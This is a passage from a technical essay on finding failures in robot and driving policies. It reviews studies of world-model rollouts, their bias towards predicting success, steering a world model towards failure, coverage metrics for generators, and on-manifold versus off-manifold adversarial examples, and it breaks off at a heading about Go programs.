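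The model was also good at comparing the policies when the background changed or a toy was present. It was harder to compare them on new objects, because all the policies did badly.

The videos helped explain some of the failures. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for a banana instead. In many failures with new objects, the robot similarly went for something more familiar. An engineer could respond by collecting more training examples with unusual objects.

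### Searching for unsafe behaviour

Before this study, *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar et al., 2025) used edited pictures of ordinary scenes to predict how much worse a policy would do. It applied an anomaly detector to the first image of each episode and did not simulate what the robot would do next. This takes much less computation than simulation, but it can't reveal a danger that only appears once the robot has started moving.

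Choromanski and colleagues looked for those dangers. They generated pairs of scenes and instructions, then used a language model to keep only pairs in which the scene contained a hazard and the safe action depended on both the scene and the instruction. They left out obviously unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could refuse those without running the policy.

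In one scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block. In the generated video, the robot touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop that still had scissors inside, which could break the screen. When the researchers repeated these scenes with real props, the robot also behaved unsafely.

These are real failures, and because they were found first in a generated video, nobody had to put a hand in front of an untested robot to discover them. But the study gives examples instead of a rate, so we can't tell what share of the unsafe videos would have matched the real robot's behavior. We also can't tell how many dangers the search missed.

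The researchers describe several other limits. The model simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was touching something else. Eight-second episodes are too short for many household tasks, and the team could not yet keep four camera views consistent for a minute or more. People also had to score every video.

### Bias towards success

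Quevedo and colleagues found a more dangerous kind of error with their method, which they later named WorldGym. They evaluated a robot policy, OpenVLA, in both a world model and LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator whose results they treated as ground truth. They then added random noise to the policy's actions to test how the world model handled movements unlike those in its training data.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
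|---|---|---|
| Original (average of four task sets) | 67% | 42% |
| Noise level 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| Noise level 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the original policy's success rate but greatly overestimated those of the noisy policies. At the lowest noise level, the policy failed 91% of the time in LIBERO but only 50% in the world model. So the world model must have turned failures into successes in at least 41 of every 100 episodes.

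Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model still ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But in the table, it gave the policy with a little noise a slightly higher success rate than the original. The standard error on the 50% is 15 percentage points, so this order could be due to chance. Even so, a tester who relied on the world model would have missed the drop in success rate from 67% to 9%.

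The errors probably came from the generated videos, not the judge. The researchers used GPT-4o to decide whether each task had succeeded, and it very rarely mistook a failure for a success when they tested it on original videos. It might do worse on generated ones, where objects can change shape or vanish.

One likely cause is the training data. Many robot recordings show a skilled operator succeeding at the task, so when a gripper closes near an object, the next image usually shows it holding the object. A model can learn this pattern without learning how precisely the gripper has to be placed. It then generates a successful grasp even when a clumsy movement leaves the gripper slightly out of position.

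This would also help explain why the Veo study found the opposite bias. The researchers changed the scene, but the movements still came from policies trained on the same kind of robot. Faults in the video, such as an object that appears or changes shape, could turn successes into failures. If so, the direction of the bias depends on what is unfamiliar to the model, and a tester can't correct it by adding a fixed number of percentage points.

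Ma and colleagues found a bias towards success on real robot tasks, including putting a banana in a basket, folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a takeaway box. They compared their model, GigaWorld-1, with three entries from the competition. The competition models often overestimated success because they generated convincing videos even when the robot's actions were poor, and two of them overestimated it across many of the steps.

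GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real success rates. Its training data included policy rollouts, and the researchers' benchmark has both failures and successes. This should reduce the bias if it comes from a lack of failures in the data. The researchers still list optimism about contact-dependent failures as a problem for future work. Their headline improvement of 14.9% is an average over measures of video quality, so it doesn't show how much better the model predicts failures.

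### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Most studies of world models report how well they rank policies. This is useful to a team that has to choose between two versions of a robot, but a model can rank policies perfectly and hide most of their failures. Suppose that

predicted success = 0.6 + 0.4 · real success

The world model predicts an 80% success rate for a policy that really succeeds 50% of the time, and 96% for one that really succeeds 90% of the time. The correlation between predicted and real success rates is exactly 1, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0. Yet the model shows only 20 failures in 100 episodes of the first policy, when there should be 50.

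Even an accurate success rate isn't enough for failure search. If a policy fails in 30% of scenarios in the world and in 30% of them in the model, these could be the same scenarios or completely different ones. In general, if the real failure rate is f and the predicted rate is g, the share of scenarios that fail in both is somewhere between

max(0, f + g − 1) and min(f, g)

With f = g = 0.3, that means anything from 0 to 30%. A tester needs to compare individual scenarios to learn what share of predicted failures are real and what share of real failures the model predicts.

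*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may rank them well but misrank a new policy that reaches new states or exploits a fault in the model. The risk is greater when engineers train and test a policy in the same world model, because training will favour any movement that the model wrongly rewards.

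### Does the agent fail in the same way?

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the failures themselves. Their main experiments used RoboTwin, a conventional simulator for two-armed robots, as the reference. They ran five policies on 20 tasks, with 50 episodes for each policy-task pair, then ran the same policies from matching starting points in each world model. Experts labelled every failure.

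They also ran the simulator a second time to see how much the results vary by chance. Without this, it would be hard to tell whether the world model caused a disagreement.

The experts separated planning failures, such as picking up the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The world models' rates for the two kinds were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, while the two runs of the simulator differed by only 6 points. If a world model shows a robot reaching for the wrong object when it would really have dropped the right one, engineers may try to fix the robot's planning instead of its execution.

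DW05 was the best model at tracking success rates, and its correlation with the simulator across policies was 0.60. For how often each policy failed at each stage of a task, its correlation was only 0.05. The second run of the simulator had correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 on the same two measures, so the stage of failure is predictable in principle.

In one task, the robot had to arrange three blocks by size. One policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of episodes and while placing a block in 16%. In the DreamDojo world model, those figures were 6% and 46%.

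Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in an object's position, angle or size that made a policy much less reliable. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions where the success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points, and measured the rates again with new random seeds. They then ran the same policy ten times in each condition inside each world model.

In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model underestimated the size of the change. One policy adjusted a bottle every time at −60° but never at −80°. Two of the seven world models predicted a drop in success rate of only 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and the other four predicted that the policy would do better at −80°.

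The 95% figure should be interpreted carefully because the researchers chose the pairs where the simulator showed a steep drop. A world model with an equally steep drop at a slightly different angle, say between −80° and −100°, would still count as having missed the change. Running the models over the whole range of angles would show whether they miss these drops or misplace them. Either mistake is serious for a tester who wants to know whether the robot is safe at −80°.

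The models were also poor at comparing policies. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was below 0.3 for six of the seven, and negative for two of those. This is much worse than in the Veo study, but the two studies used different robots, tasks and policies, and RoboTwin's actual success rates were measured in a simulator. Each correlation is also based on only five policies per task. The results are a reason to test every world model on the task it will be used for, instead of assuming that success in one study carries over.

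### Steering a world model towards failure

When a world model allows for several outcomes, a tester may miss a failure only because they sampled too few of them. If an open bag of coffee beans spills in 2% of generated videos, a tester who generates ten videos has an 82% chance of never seeing a spill. Seo and colleagues' method, *StressDream*, searches for the spill directly.

The method keeps the robot's actions fixed and changes the random noise from which a diffusion model generates its video. A vision-language model answers a question such as "Is the coffee bean spilled?", and the search tries to increase

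log p(yes | video) − log p(no | video)

It uses gradients to do this because the noise contains too many numbers for random changes to work. The noise for a Vista driving video has 921,600 numbers.

A search over that many numbers can easily produce nonsense, so the method also penalises unusual noise. One part of the penalty is (‖ε‖ − √D)², where ε is the noise and D is the number of values in it. As with the latent vectors of image generators, this keeps the noise near its typical length, about 960 for Vista. The other two parts penalise regular patterns across the image and correlations between the noise values.

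The researchers first tried this on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses at random. They knew the true rules, so they could run 10,000 simulations of each action sequence to find out whether the car could enter a forbidden area. The method detected most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Without the penalty on unusual noise, it reported many failures that could not happen.

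They then tested it on 100 recorded failures of a real robot in six tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. Steering raised the share of failures that the world model reproduced from 54% to 94%. Steering could make beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one, and it did not make sticky sweets spill.

Steering also produced failures for some recordings in which the robot had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these recordings show risky movements that happened to work. That is plausible and has some indirect support. When they trained a policy to give less weight to the flagged recordings, its success rate on the real robot rose from 39% to 71%, and it did better in every task than a policy that gave all recordings equal weight. Repeating each flagged movement many times on the robot would be a more direct test.

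The method only helps with failures that somebody has thought of, since the tester has to describe the event in words. It also can't produce outcomes that the world model has never learned, as the collision experiment showed. The researchers say that "plausible" means plausible according to the model, which may be wrong about the world.

Steering also doesn't show how often a failure happens. Ordinary sampling might show that beans spill in 2% of the model's videos, while a steered video shows only that the model can generate a spill. The experiments tested fixed sequences of actions, so they don't show how a policy would react if it saw the beans starting to fall.

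Computing time is another limit. Generating one Vista video takes one or two minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and steering it takes about 30 minutes. A team could do this for a few hundred important scenes, but not for every scenario in a large search.

### Confirming the failures elsewhere

A tester can also use the world model only to decide what to test next. *DreamTest* (October 2026) uses one to rank candidate scenarios, then runs the promising ones in the simulator to check whether the agent really fails.

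Using a world model to rank scenarios for testing in a simulator changes the consequences of the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts a failure, the simulator run shows the error and only some computing time is wasted. Wrongly predicting a success is worse, because the scenario drops down the list and may never be simulated. A bias towards success would therefore still hide failures, particularly those that depend on precise contact.

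The team can check for missed failures by also simulating a random sample of the scenarios that the world model ranked low. Suppose the team simulates the top 500 of 10,000 candidates, then picks 300 of the other 9,500 at random and finds that the agent fails in 6 of them. That 2% failure rate suggests that there are about 190 failures among the 9,500 scenarios the team would otherwise have ignored.

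This check works only when the simulator can represent the scenario properly. A simulator is good for testing whether a car can stop in time, but poor for testing whether beans spill from a soft bag. The team needs a real robot to test the spill, as in the Veo safety tests.

Another option is to let the world model generate only what the agent sees. The 2026 survey of video models describes OmniDreams, a driving system that generates the camera images inside a simulator, while other parts of the simulator control the traffic and physics. A generated image can still mislead the agent, but it can't make two cars pass through each other without the simulator recording a collision.

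### Claims that rollouts alone can support

Some evidence from a rollout depends very little on the world model's physics. If a robot is told to pick up a brush and heads straight for a banana, the policy has made that choice from an image that a tester can inspect, and if the image is realistic, the choice is good evidence of a fault in the policy. But whether the banana would then slip out of the gripper depends on how the model predicts contact, which is where these models are weakest.

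A tester can therefore report what an agent chose in particular generated scenes and list the apparent failures as candidates for further testing. The tester can call them failures of the real agent only if they also occur in a trusted simulator or on the real system.

A claim that one policy is better than another is reasonable if real trials have confirmed the same world model's rankings of similar policies on similar tasks. The claim is much weaker if the new policy moves differently from the earlier ones. WorldGym's results suggest that even slight noise in the actions can make the comparison unreliable.

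Rollouts in a learned world model can't establish a robot's success rate on their own, because their estimates can be too high or too low, sometimes by more than 40 percentage points. Nor can they establish the angle or distance at which the robot stops being reliable. A team making either claim needs matched real-world trials, and should report how often the rollouts and trials agree, with separate figures for successes and failures.

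Claims that an agent is safe because it did not fail need the most caution. A thousand successful rollouts might mean that the agent is reliable, or that the world model predicted success where the agent's actions would really have failed. Generating another thousand with the same model would not help determine which explanation is correct.

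## Measuring what the generator leaves out

To find scenarios that a generator can't produce, a tester needs real scenarios from outside the generator's training data and a way to compare them with its output. Some methods give the whole generator a single score, while others identify which objects or features are missing.

### Reconstructing real scenarios

The most direct test takes a real scenario x and looks for the latent vector that makes the generator G reproduce it as closely as possible:

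z* = the z that minimises ℓ(G(z), x)

Here ℓ measures the difference between two scenarios. If the smallest difference found is larger than a tolerance τ, the tester counts x as an omission. The omission rate is the share of real scenarios counted as omissions.

The real scenarios must not come from the training data, because a generator can sometimes reproduce memorised examples without being able to produce anything similar. The tester should also keep the length of z within its usual range, since the generator would almost never produce a scenario that needs an extremely unlikely vector. This restriction is essential for flow models because they are invertible, so every input has a latent vector that reproduces it exactly, whether or not that vector is likely.

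A poor optimiser makes the measured omission rate too high, because images the generator can produce are counted as omissions when the optimiser fails to reconstruct them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, tried to reconstruct 100 images that a 15-layer GAN had generated itself. A perfect latent vector exists for every such image, but gradient descent on z didn't find it. A network trained to map images back to latent vectors did little better.

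Trying the optimiser on generated scenarios first shows how large this error is. If it fails on a share e of them, and a share u of the real scenarios really lie outside the generator's range, then

observed failure rate = u + (1 − u)·e

and so u = (observed − e) / (1 − e). An optimiser that fails on 20% of generated scenarios and 25% of real ones implies an omission rate of about 6%, not 25%. This assumes that real scenarios within the range are no harder to reconstruct than generated ones. If they are harder, the true omission rate is lower still.

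Bau and colleagues avoided the problem by reconstructing images from the middle of the generator. They split it into early and later layers, and searched for the values r that the early layers would have to pass on to reproduce an image. The later layers can produce any image that the whole generator can, so if no r reproduces a photograph, no z can either. Searching for r is much easier than searching for z, and it reconstructed generated images with an accuracy above 99%. A large error on a real photograph is therefore strong evidence that the generator leaves something out.

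A good reconstruction from r doesn't prove that the generator can produce the photograph, because the early layers may never output that r. To prove it, the tester needs to find a z that works. Using both searches gives a range for the omission rate. The lower limit is the share of scenarios that even the later layers can't reproduce, and the upper limit is the share for which the tester found no working z.

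If the tolerance is too strict, every real scene counts as an omission, because no generator reproduces a scene exactly. If it is too loose, real omissions go uncounted. Suppose a recorded traffic scene has ten vehicles, and the reconstruction places nine exactly but puts the tenth 3 metres from its true path. The average error is only 0.3 metres, so the scene may pass, even though a 3-metre error can turn a near miss into an ordinary drive.

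Reconstructions can also look plausible while changing what is in the scene. When Bau and colleagues used a bedroom generator to reconstruct a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the result resembled a bed with a white sheet. A tester could ask people whether each reconstruction in a sample keeps the important content, then choose the tolerance that best matches their judgements.

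### Precision, recall, density and coverage

A cheaper approach compares a set of real examples with a set of generated ones. A neural network first turns every example into a list of features, so that similar examples lie close together. The tester then draws a sphere around each example, just large enough to reach its kth nearest neighbour in the same set. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced two scores based on these spheres, and Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements. For M generated examples:

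- precision = the share of generated examples inside at least one real example's sphere
- recall = the share of real examples inside at least one generated example's sphere
- density = (1/kM) · the total number of real spheres that each generated example falls in, added up over all generated examples
- coverage = the share of real examples whose own sphere contains at least one generated example.

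Precision and density measure realism. Recall and coverage measure omissions, but they can give very different answers. Suppose each scenario is a car cutting in front of another, described only by the gap between them in metres:

- real gaps: 4, 5, 20, 22, 26
- generated gaps: −4, 19, 21, 23, 25

The generator never produces the dangerous gaps of 4 and 5 metres. It also produces one impossible scenario, in which the cars overlap by 4 metres. With k = 1, the nearest neighbour of the real gap of 20 is 22, so its sphere runs from 18 to 22. The four scores are:

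| Score | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | Only the impossible scenario is outside every real sphere |
| Recall | 100% | The impossible scenario's sphere runs from −27 to 19, which takes in the gaps of 4 and 5 |
| Density | 1.2 | The gaps of 21 and 23 each fall in two real spheres and count twice |
| Coverage | 60% | No generated gap is close to 4 or 5 |

Without the impossible scenario, recall would be 60%. That one bad output hid both omissions because an isolated example has a huge sphere. Naeem and colleagues found the same effect with generated photographs. When they added the strangest outputs to the set, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

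Coverage is also more sensitive than recall when a generator produces too few examples of most categories. Naeem and colleagues started with ten clusters of data and gradually moved the generated examples into one of them. Coverage fell steadily, while recall barely changed until that cluster held 90% of the generated examples.

A perfect generator doesn't get a coverage of 100%. If real and generated examples come from the same distribution, about half of any example's nearest neighbours should be generated. The chance that the nearest k are all real is then about 1/2ᵏ, so in large samples the expected coverage is

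1 − 1/2ᵏ

With k = 5 this is 96.9%, so the missing 3% is not evidence that the generator leaves anything out. In the example above, with k = 1 and only five gaps of each kind, a perfect generator would average 56%. A real test needs far more examples and a larger k.

A single generated example is enough to cover a real one, so coverage can stay high where the generator produces far too few examples. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, correct this by counting the generated examples in each real sphere:

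clipped coverage = average over real examples of min(nᵢ/k, 1), then rescaled

Here nᵢ is the number of generated examples in sphere i. After the rescaling, a score of 0.4 means the generated set covers the real data as well as a mixture of 40% real examples and 60% useless ones. The best generators scored only about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of faces, and about 0.7 on bedrooms. A chest X-ray generator scored 0.03.

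Even clipped coverage can rise while rare scenarios disappear. Salvy and colleagues measured it for a StyleGAN bedroom generator under truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards their average. Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.7 raised the score because the generator produced more of the common kinds of bedroom. At ψ = 0.5 the score fell, and many real bedrooms had no generated neighbours at all. Listing the real examples with no generated neighbours is therefore more useful than reporting only the average score.

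Rare types of scenario also barely affect an average. If a generator leaves out a type that makes up 0.1% of the real data, clipped coverage falls by about 0.001. That is smaller than the random variation between samples, which was as large as 0.008 in tests with 50,000 images.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of these measures on simple artificial data, and every one failed many of the checks. One failure is particularly important for scenarios. None of the measures passed when real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension but matched in many others, largely because ordinary distance averages the difference away. For example, a traffic generator might match recorded driving in 60 respects but never produce a car on the wrong side of the road. Clipped coverage, a newer measure, also failed this check when Salvy and colleagues ran it.

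Räisä and colleagues conclude that no existing measure can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Salvy and colleagues designed their rescaling to answer this objection. It makes the number easier to interpret, but only for differences the features pick up.

The choice of features can change the scores greatly. When Naeem and colleagues scored a GAN's handwritten digits, density was 0.047 with features from a network trained on photographs and 0.491 with features from a network with random weights. The same switch raised a sound generator's coverage from 0.020 to 0.653. A team testing robots or cars has to show that its features separate the scenarios it cares about before the scores mean much.

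### Object classes that disappear

A low coverage score doesn't show what is missing. To find out, Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. They then compared the average area each class took up in the two sets.

A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. A similar GAN trained on bedrooms left out objects including people, cushions, carpets and lamps. When the researchers reconstructed photographs that contained the missing objects, large human figures were gone, rather than blurred or badly drawn, and the rest of the scene looked normal. A person checking the realism of generated scenes would see nothing wrong with an empty churchyard, and a failure search through that generator would rarely test what an agent does around people.

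The researchers also combined the differences into one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

The vectors μ_g and μ_t hold the average area of each class in the generated and training images, and the matrices Σ_g and Σ_t describe how the areas vary together. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs scored 5.6 against each other. StyleGAN scored 22.6, the GAN in the reconstruction tests 85.2, and an older GAN 428.4. Even StyleGAN, the best of the three, produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

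This method is limited to what the segmentation network can label, and it can't detect when the generator leaves out unusual arrangements of ordinary objects. For example, a street generator could produce the right number of pedestrians but never put one between two parked cars. The network may also mislabel generated objects that look slightly odd.

Rarity alone doesn't explain which objects disappear. Bau and colleagues point out that people were more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the GAN dropped people. So a tester can't assume that a generator has learned everything that appears often in its data.

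### Comparing 32,000 visual concepts

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list of objects with concepts that a network learns by itself. The network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites an image's features as a combination of a few concepts from a dictionary of 32,000. Because only a few can be active at once, each concept tends to match something recognisable, such as a palm tree or a kind of shadow.

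They tested four generators that turn text into images: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take 10,000 images with captions from LAION-5B, the web collection on which all four generators trained.
2. Give each caption to a generator, so that every real image has a generated counterpart.
3. Run both images through DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and then through the sparse autoencoder. This gives an activation ξₖ for each concept k, which is higher when the concept is more strongly present.
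4. Compare the average activations in the two sets.

The comparison uses the score

δ(k) = σ(average ξₖ in generated images − average ξₖ in real images)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A concept that is equally strong in both sets gets 0.5. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

The suppressed concepts include bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. None of the four generators produced plain white areas on documents, even when the caption mentioned them. Exaggerated concepts include palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. For all four generators, the distribution of scores had a longer tail on the suppressed side.

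The generators shared some gaps but not others. Scores for the two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated at 0.82, while those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew correctly. Running the same test on two unrelated generators would therefore show some omissions that a tester can fix by switching generators.

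Rare concepts generally had the largest gaps between real and generated images. This is bad for failure search, where the rare cases matter most.

The formula for δ compares a concept's average activation in the real and generated images, not how often the concept appears, so δ = 0.1 doesn't mean the concept is nine times rarer in the generated images. For δ to fall below 0.1, the average activation must be more than ln 9, or about 2.2, lower in the generated images than in the real ones. Activations can't be negative, so a concept whose average in the real images is below 2.2 could never count as suppressed, even if the generator never drew it. A concept that appeared in one real image in 1,000 would need an activation above about 2,200 in that image to count as suppressed.

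The study nevertheless reports large gaps for rare concepts, which suggests that its calculation scales the activations in a way the formula doesn't show. Anyone who wants to use the score on their own data should check the scaling first, or instead compare how many images contain each concept.

The theory behind the score also assumes that concepts occur independently and that DINOv2 represents them in a way the autoencoder can separate. Concepts in road scenes are clearly not independent, since snow, low light and headlights often occur together. Bohacek and colleagues argue that the method is useful even when the assumptions fail, and the bird feeder and document examples support this. But a generator could score well on snow and on cyclists without ever producing a cyclist in snow.

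Some apparent omissions may come from the captions. If a photograph shows a bird feeder but its caption mentions only a garden, the generator may leave the feeder out. The researchers acknowledge that vague captions caused some of the largest differences between individual images. They also found some of the closest matches were copies of patterns from the training data, so a small difference doesn't prove that a generator can produce new examples of a concept.

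The sample is small for rare concepts. A concept that occurs in one image in 5,000 would appear about twice in 10,000 images, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all. The test can't detect concepts that DINOv2 or the autoencoder doesn't represent. Because the real images come from the collection that the generators trained on, the test can find concepts that a generator failed to learn, but not those missing from the collection.

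The results are from four old generators. Bohacek and colleagues mention Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as related work but did not test them. Image generators have improved a great deal since, and newer ones may well be able to draw bird feeders. The researchers released their autoencoder and code, so a team can test the generator it uses instead of relying on these examples.

### Coverage of the latent space

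Input distribution coverage instead measures how much of a latent space a set of tests has explored. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, first discard any test input that an out-of-distribution detector rejects. This detector works much like the automated validators that filter reported failures. A VAE's encoder turns the remaining inputs into latent vectors. The method then drops vectors of unusual length, ignores latent dimensions that carry no information, and divides the others into intervals, as the test generator CIT4DNN does.

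The score counts combinations of intervals across t dimensions at a time:

coverage = combinations that appear in the tests / combinations that are possible within the chosen lengths

Testers can keep the number of combinations manageable by covering only a few dimensions at a time. With ten dimensions and 20 intervals in each, there are about 10¹³ ways to choose an interval in every dimension. But there are only 120 ways to choose three of the dimensions, each with 8,000 combinations of intervals, which makes 960,000 combinations in total. Each test covers 120 of these, one for each choice of three dimensions, so complete coverage takes at least 8,000 tests. Testers can also choose how much of the distribution to include, for example 95% for an ordinary system and 99.999% for a critical one.

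This is a good way to find parts of the latent space that a search has neglected. A search might find 500 failures that all come from the same few combinations. The score would show this, although the latent dimensions may not correspond to anything an engineer can name.

But the score can reach 100% no matter how much the generator leaves out. Both numbers in the fraction come from the VAE's latent space, so the total excludes scenarios outside the VAE's range. If the VAE was trained only on dry roads, a test set with no snow can still cover every combination. Dola reports that CIT4DNN's tests reach 100%.

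Adding a picture of a snowy road wouldn't change this. The detector would probably reject it, as a validator would. If it didn't, the encoder would still give the picture a latent vector, and the method would count it as one of the dry-road combinations. *TEASMA* (2023) likewise notes that the VAE's latent representation is only usable for inputs from the distribution it learned.

### Measures for a driving or robotics team

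Driving scenarios often consist of positions and speeds, so a team can start by comparing recorded and generated traffic directly, without a segmentation network, on measures such as the gap when a car cuts in, the hardest braking and the number of pedestrians on the road. Pairs of these are worth counting too, because a generator may produce hard braking and short gaps but never both at once. For a robot that works from camera images, the team can use a segmentation network to count objects and a sparse autoencoder to look for differences that nobody thought to list.

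Coverage is useful next for finding recordings that have no generated neighbours. Given the problem with single dimensions, I would calculate it separately for small groups of features, such as the movements of the two closest vehicles, instead of for the whole scene. An engineer can then replay the uncovered recordings and see what they have in common.

The most informative test for failure search is whether the generator can reconstruct recorded incidents, such as crashes, near misses, and moments when a safety driver took over or a robot dropped something. None of the studies in this section did this for driving or robots, so this test design is an inference from the work on images. The closest study is StressDream, which steered a world model towards recorded robot failures. It checked only whether the generated video showed the same kind of failure, an easier standard to meet than reproducing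 the scene.

The team would keep whole incidents out of the generator's training data, not just some of their frames, because two moments from the same drive are nearly identical. It would then search from several starting points for latent vectors of ordinary length. STRIVE begins from latent vectors that represent a recorded scene, so much of the software needed for traffic models already exists.

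The tolerance should depend on what made the incident dangerous. For a near miss, the team might require the two closest vehicles to stay within half a metre of their recorded paths during the last two seconds, and allow larger errors for other road users. The team should also run the agent in the reconstructed scene. If the agent fails in the recording but succeeds in the reconstruction, the generator has probably removed what made the scene difficult, even if the positions are within tolerance.

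The incident results should be compared with results on both generated scenes and ordinary recordings. Suppose the optimiser fails on 2% of generated scenes, 5% of ordinary recordings and 30% of incidents. Using the earlier formula to correct for the optimiser's own failures, we can estimate that the generator leaves out about 3% of ordinary driving and 29% of incidents. A team that tested only ordinary recordings would think its generator was nearly complete.

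Most teams will have few incidents to test. If 12 out of 40 can't be reconstructed, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 17 to 47%, before any correction. The recorded incidents are also a biased sample, since they come from places and conditions in which the agent has already operated. Using the omission rate to set a limit on risk therefore requires further assumptions. But the team can immediately add the 12 recordings directly to its tests and look for what the generator would need to learn to produce them.

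## Searching for failures outside the generator's range

A tester who knows that a generator leaves scenarios out can search without it. This is only worth doing if the failures outside the generator's range have different causes from those inside it. If the same faults caused both, fixing the faults found inside the range would also fix the failures outside it.

### Two kinds of failure in image classifiers

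Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared the two for image classifiers. The "data manifold" is the thin region, among all possible combinations of pixel values, where real images lie. To know the manifold exactly, Stutz and his co-authors wrote a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, sizes and rotations. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold with a separate generator for each class.

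They attacked each classifier in two ways. The regular attack changes every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack changes an image's latent vector z instead:

find the ζ that maximises loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3

Here f is the classifier, dec is the decoder and y is the correct label. The result counts as an on-manifold failure only if y is still the most probable label under the true data distribution.

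For the drawn letters, the researchers then looked for the point on the manifold closest to each image the regular attack produced. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. They reason that after good training, the classifier's loss is low and nearly constant across the manifold, so the quickest way to raise it is to move away from the data.

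The main experiment varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the classifiers made fewer errors on ordinary test images and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the regular attack's success rate barely changed. For one simple type of network, it stayed close to 100% however accurate the network became. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

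Training on the on-manifold failures also improved accuracy, especially when there were few training images, but it did little to protect against the regular attack. A team that fixes only the failures found with its generator could likewise end up with a system that improves on familiar scenarios but stays just as fragile elsewhere.

The experiment provides limited evidence about hidden failures because its off-manifold images were ordinary pictures with noise added. A hidden failure might instead involve a real snowy road of a kind missing from the training data. The study shows that a system's weaknesses inside and outside the data region can be separate, but not that a classifier treats an unfamiliar real scene the way it treats noise.

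### Failures that random sampling misses

Some failures lie on the data manifold but are almost impossible to find by sampling. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

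The researchers then searched for errors by following the gradient and moving the point back onto its own sphere after each step, so every point stayed valid and kept its label. On the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on the sphere can't be far away. If a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

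Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives 0.23. Making the model 100,000 times more accurate only a little more than doubles the distance.

Real data need not behave like this. For handwritten digits, a hypothetical set of errors can cover 1% of images and lie at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of only 1.3, much closer than the geometry of the digits requires. But the spheres do show that a search inside the generator's range is still useful after millions of random scenarios have passed, and that a rare failure can look ordinary.

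### Objections to the division

Later work casts doubt on a clean division between on-manifold and off-manifold failures. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that approximate on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, whereas Stutz and colleagues had found on-manifold failures much harder to obtain. The attacks are only approximately on-manifold because an imperfect generator can produce images slightly off the true manifold.

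*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) argues that it is extremely hard to decide whether a natural image is on or off the data manifold, so it uses artificial datasets whose generating process is known. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the earlier experiments, including those of Stutz and colleagues, used synthetic data and small datasets. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) redefines the distinction between on and off the manifold by how much each feature varies in the data, which would make it a matter of degree.

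Some evidence also suggests that models with greater weaknesses near the data tend to have greater weaknesses far from it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured how far an input has to move before a model recognises it as, for example, a truck. Across models, the distance starting from random noise correlated strongly with the distance starting from natural images.

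A tester can avoid much of this dispute, because the practical question is whether a search constrained by the generator could have found a given failure. The answer depends on the generator, not the true manifold, and trying to reconstruct the failure with the generator gives evidence about it.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

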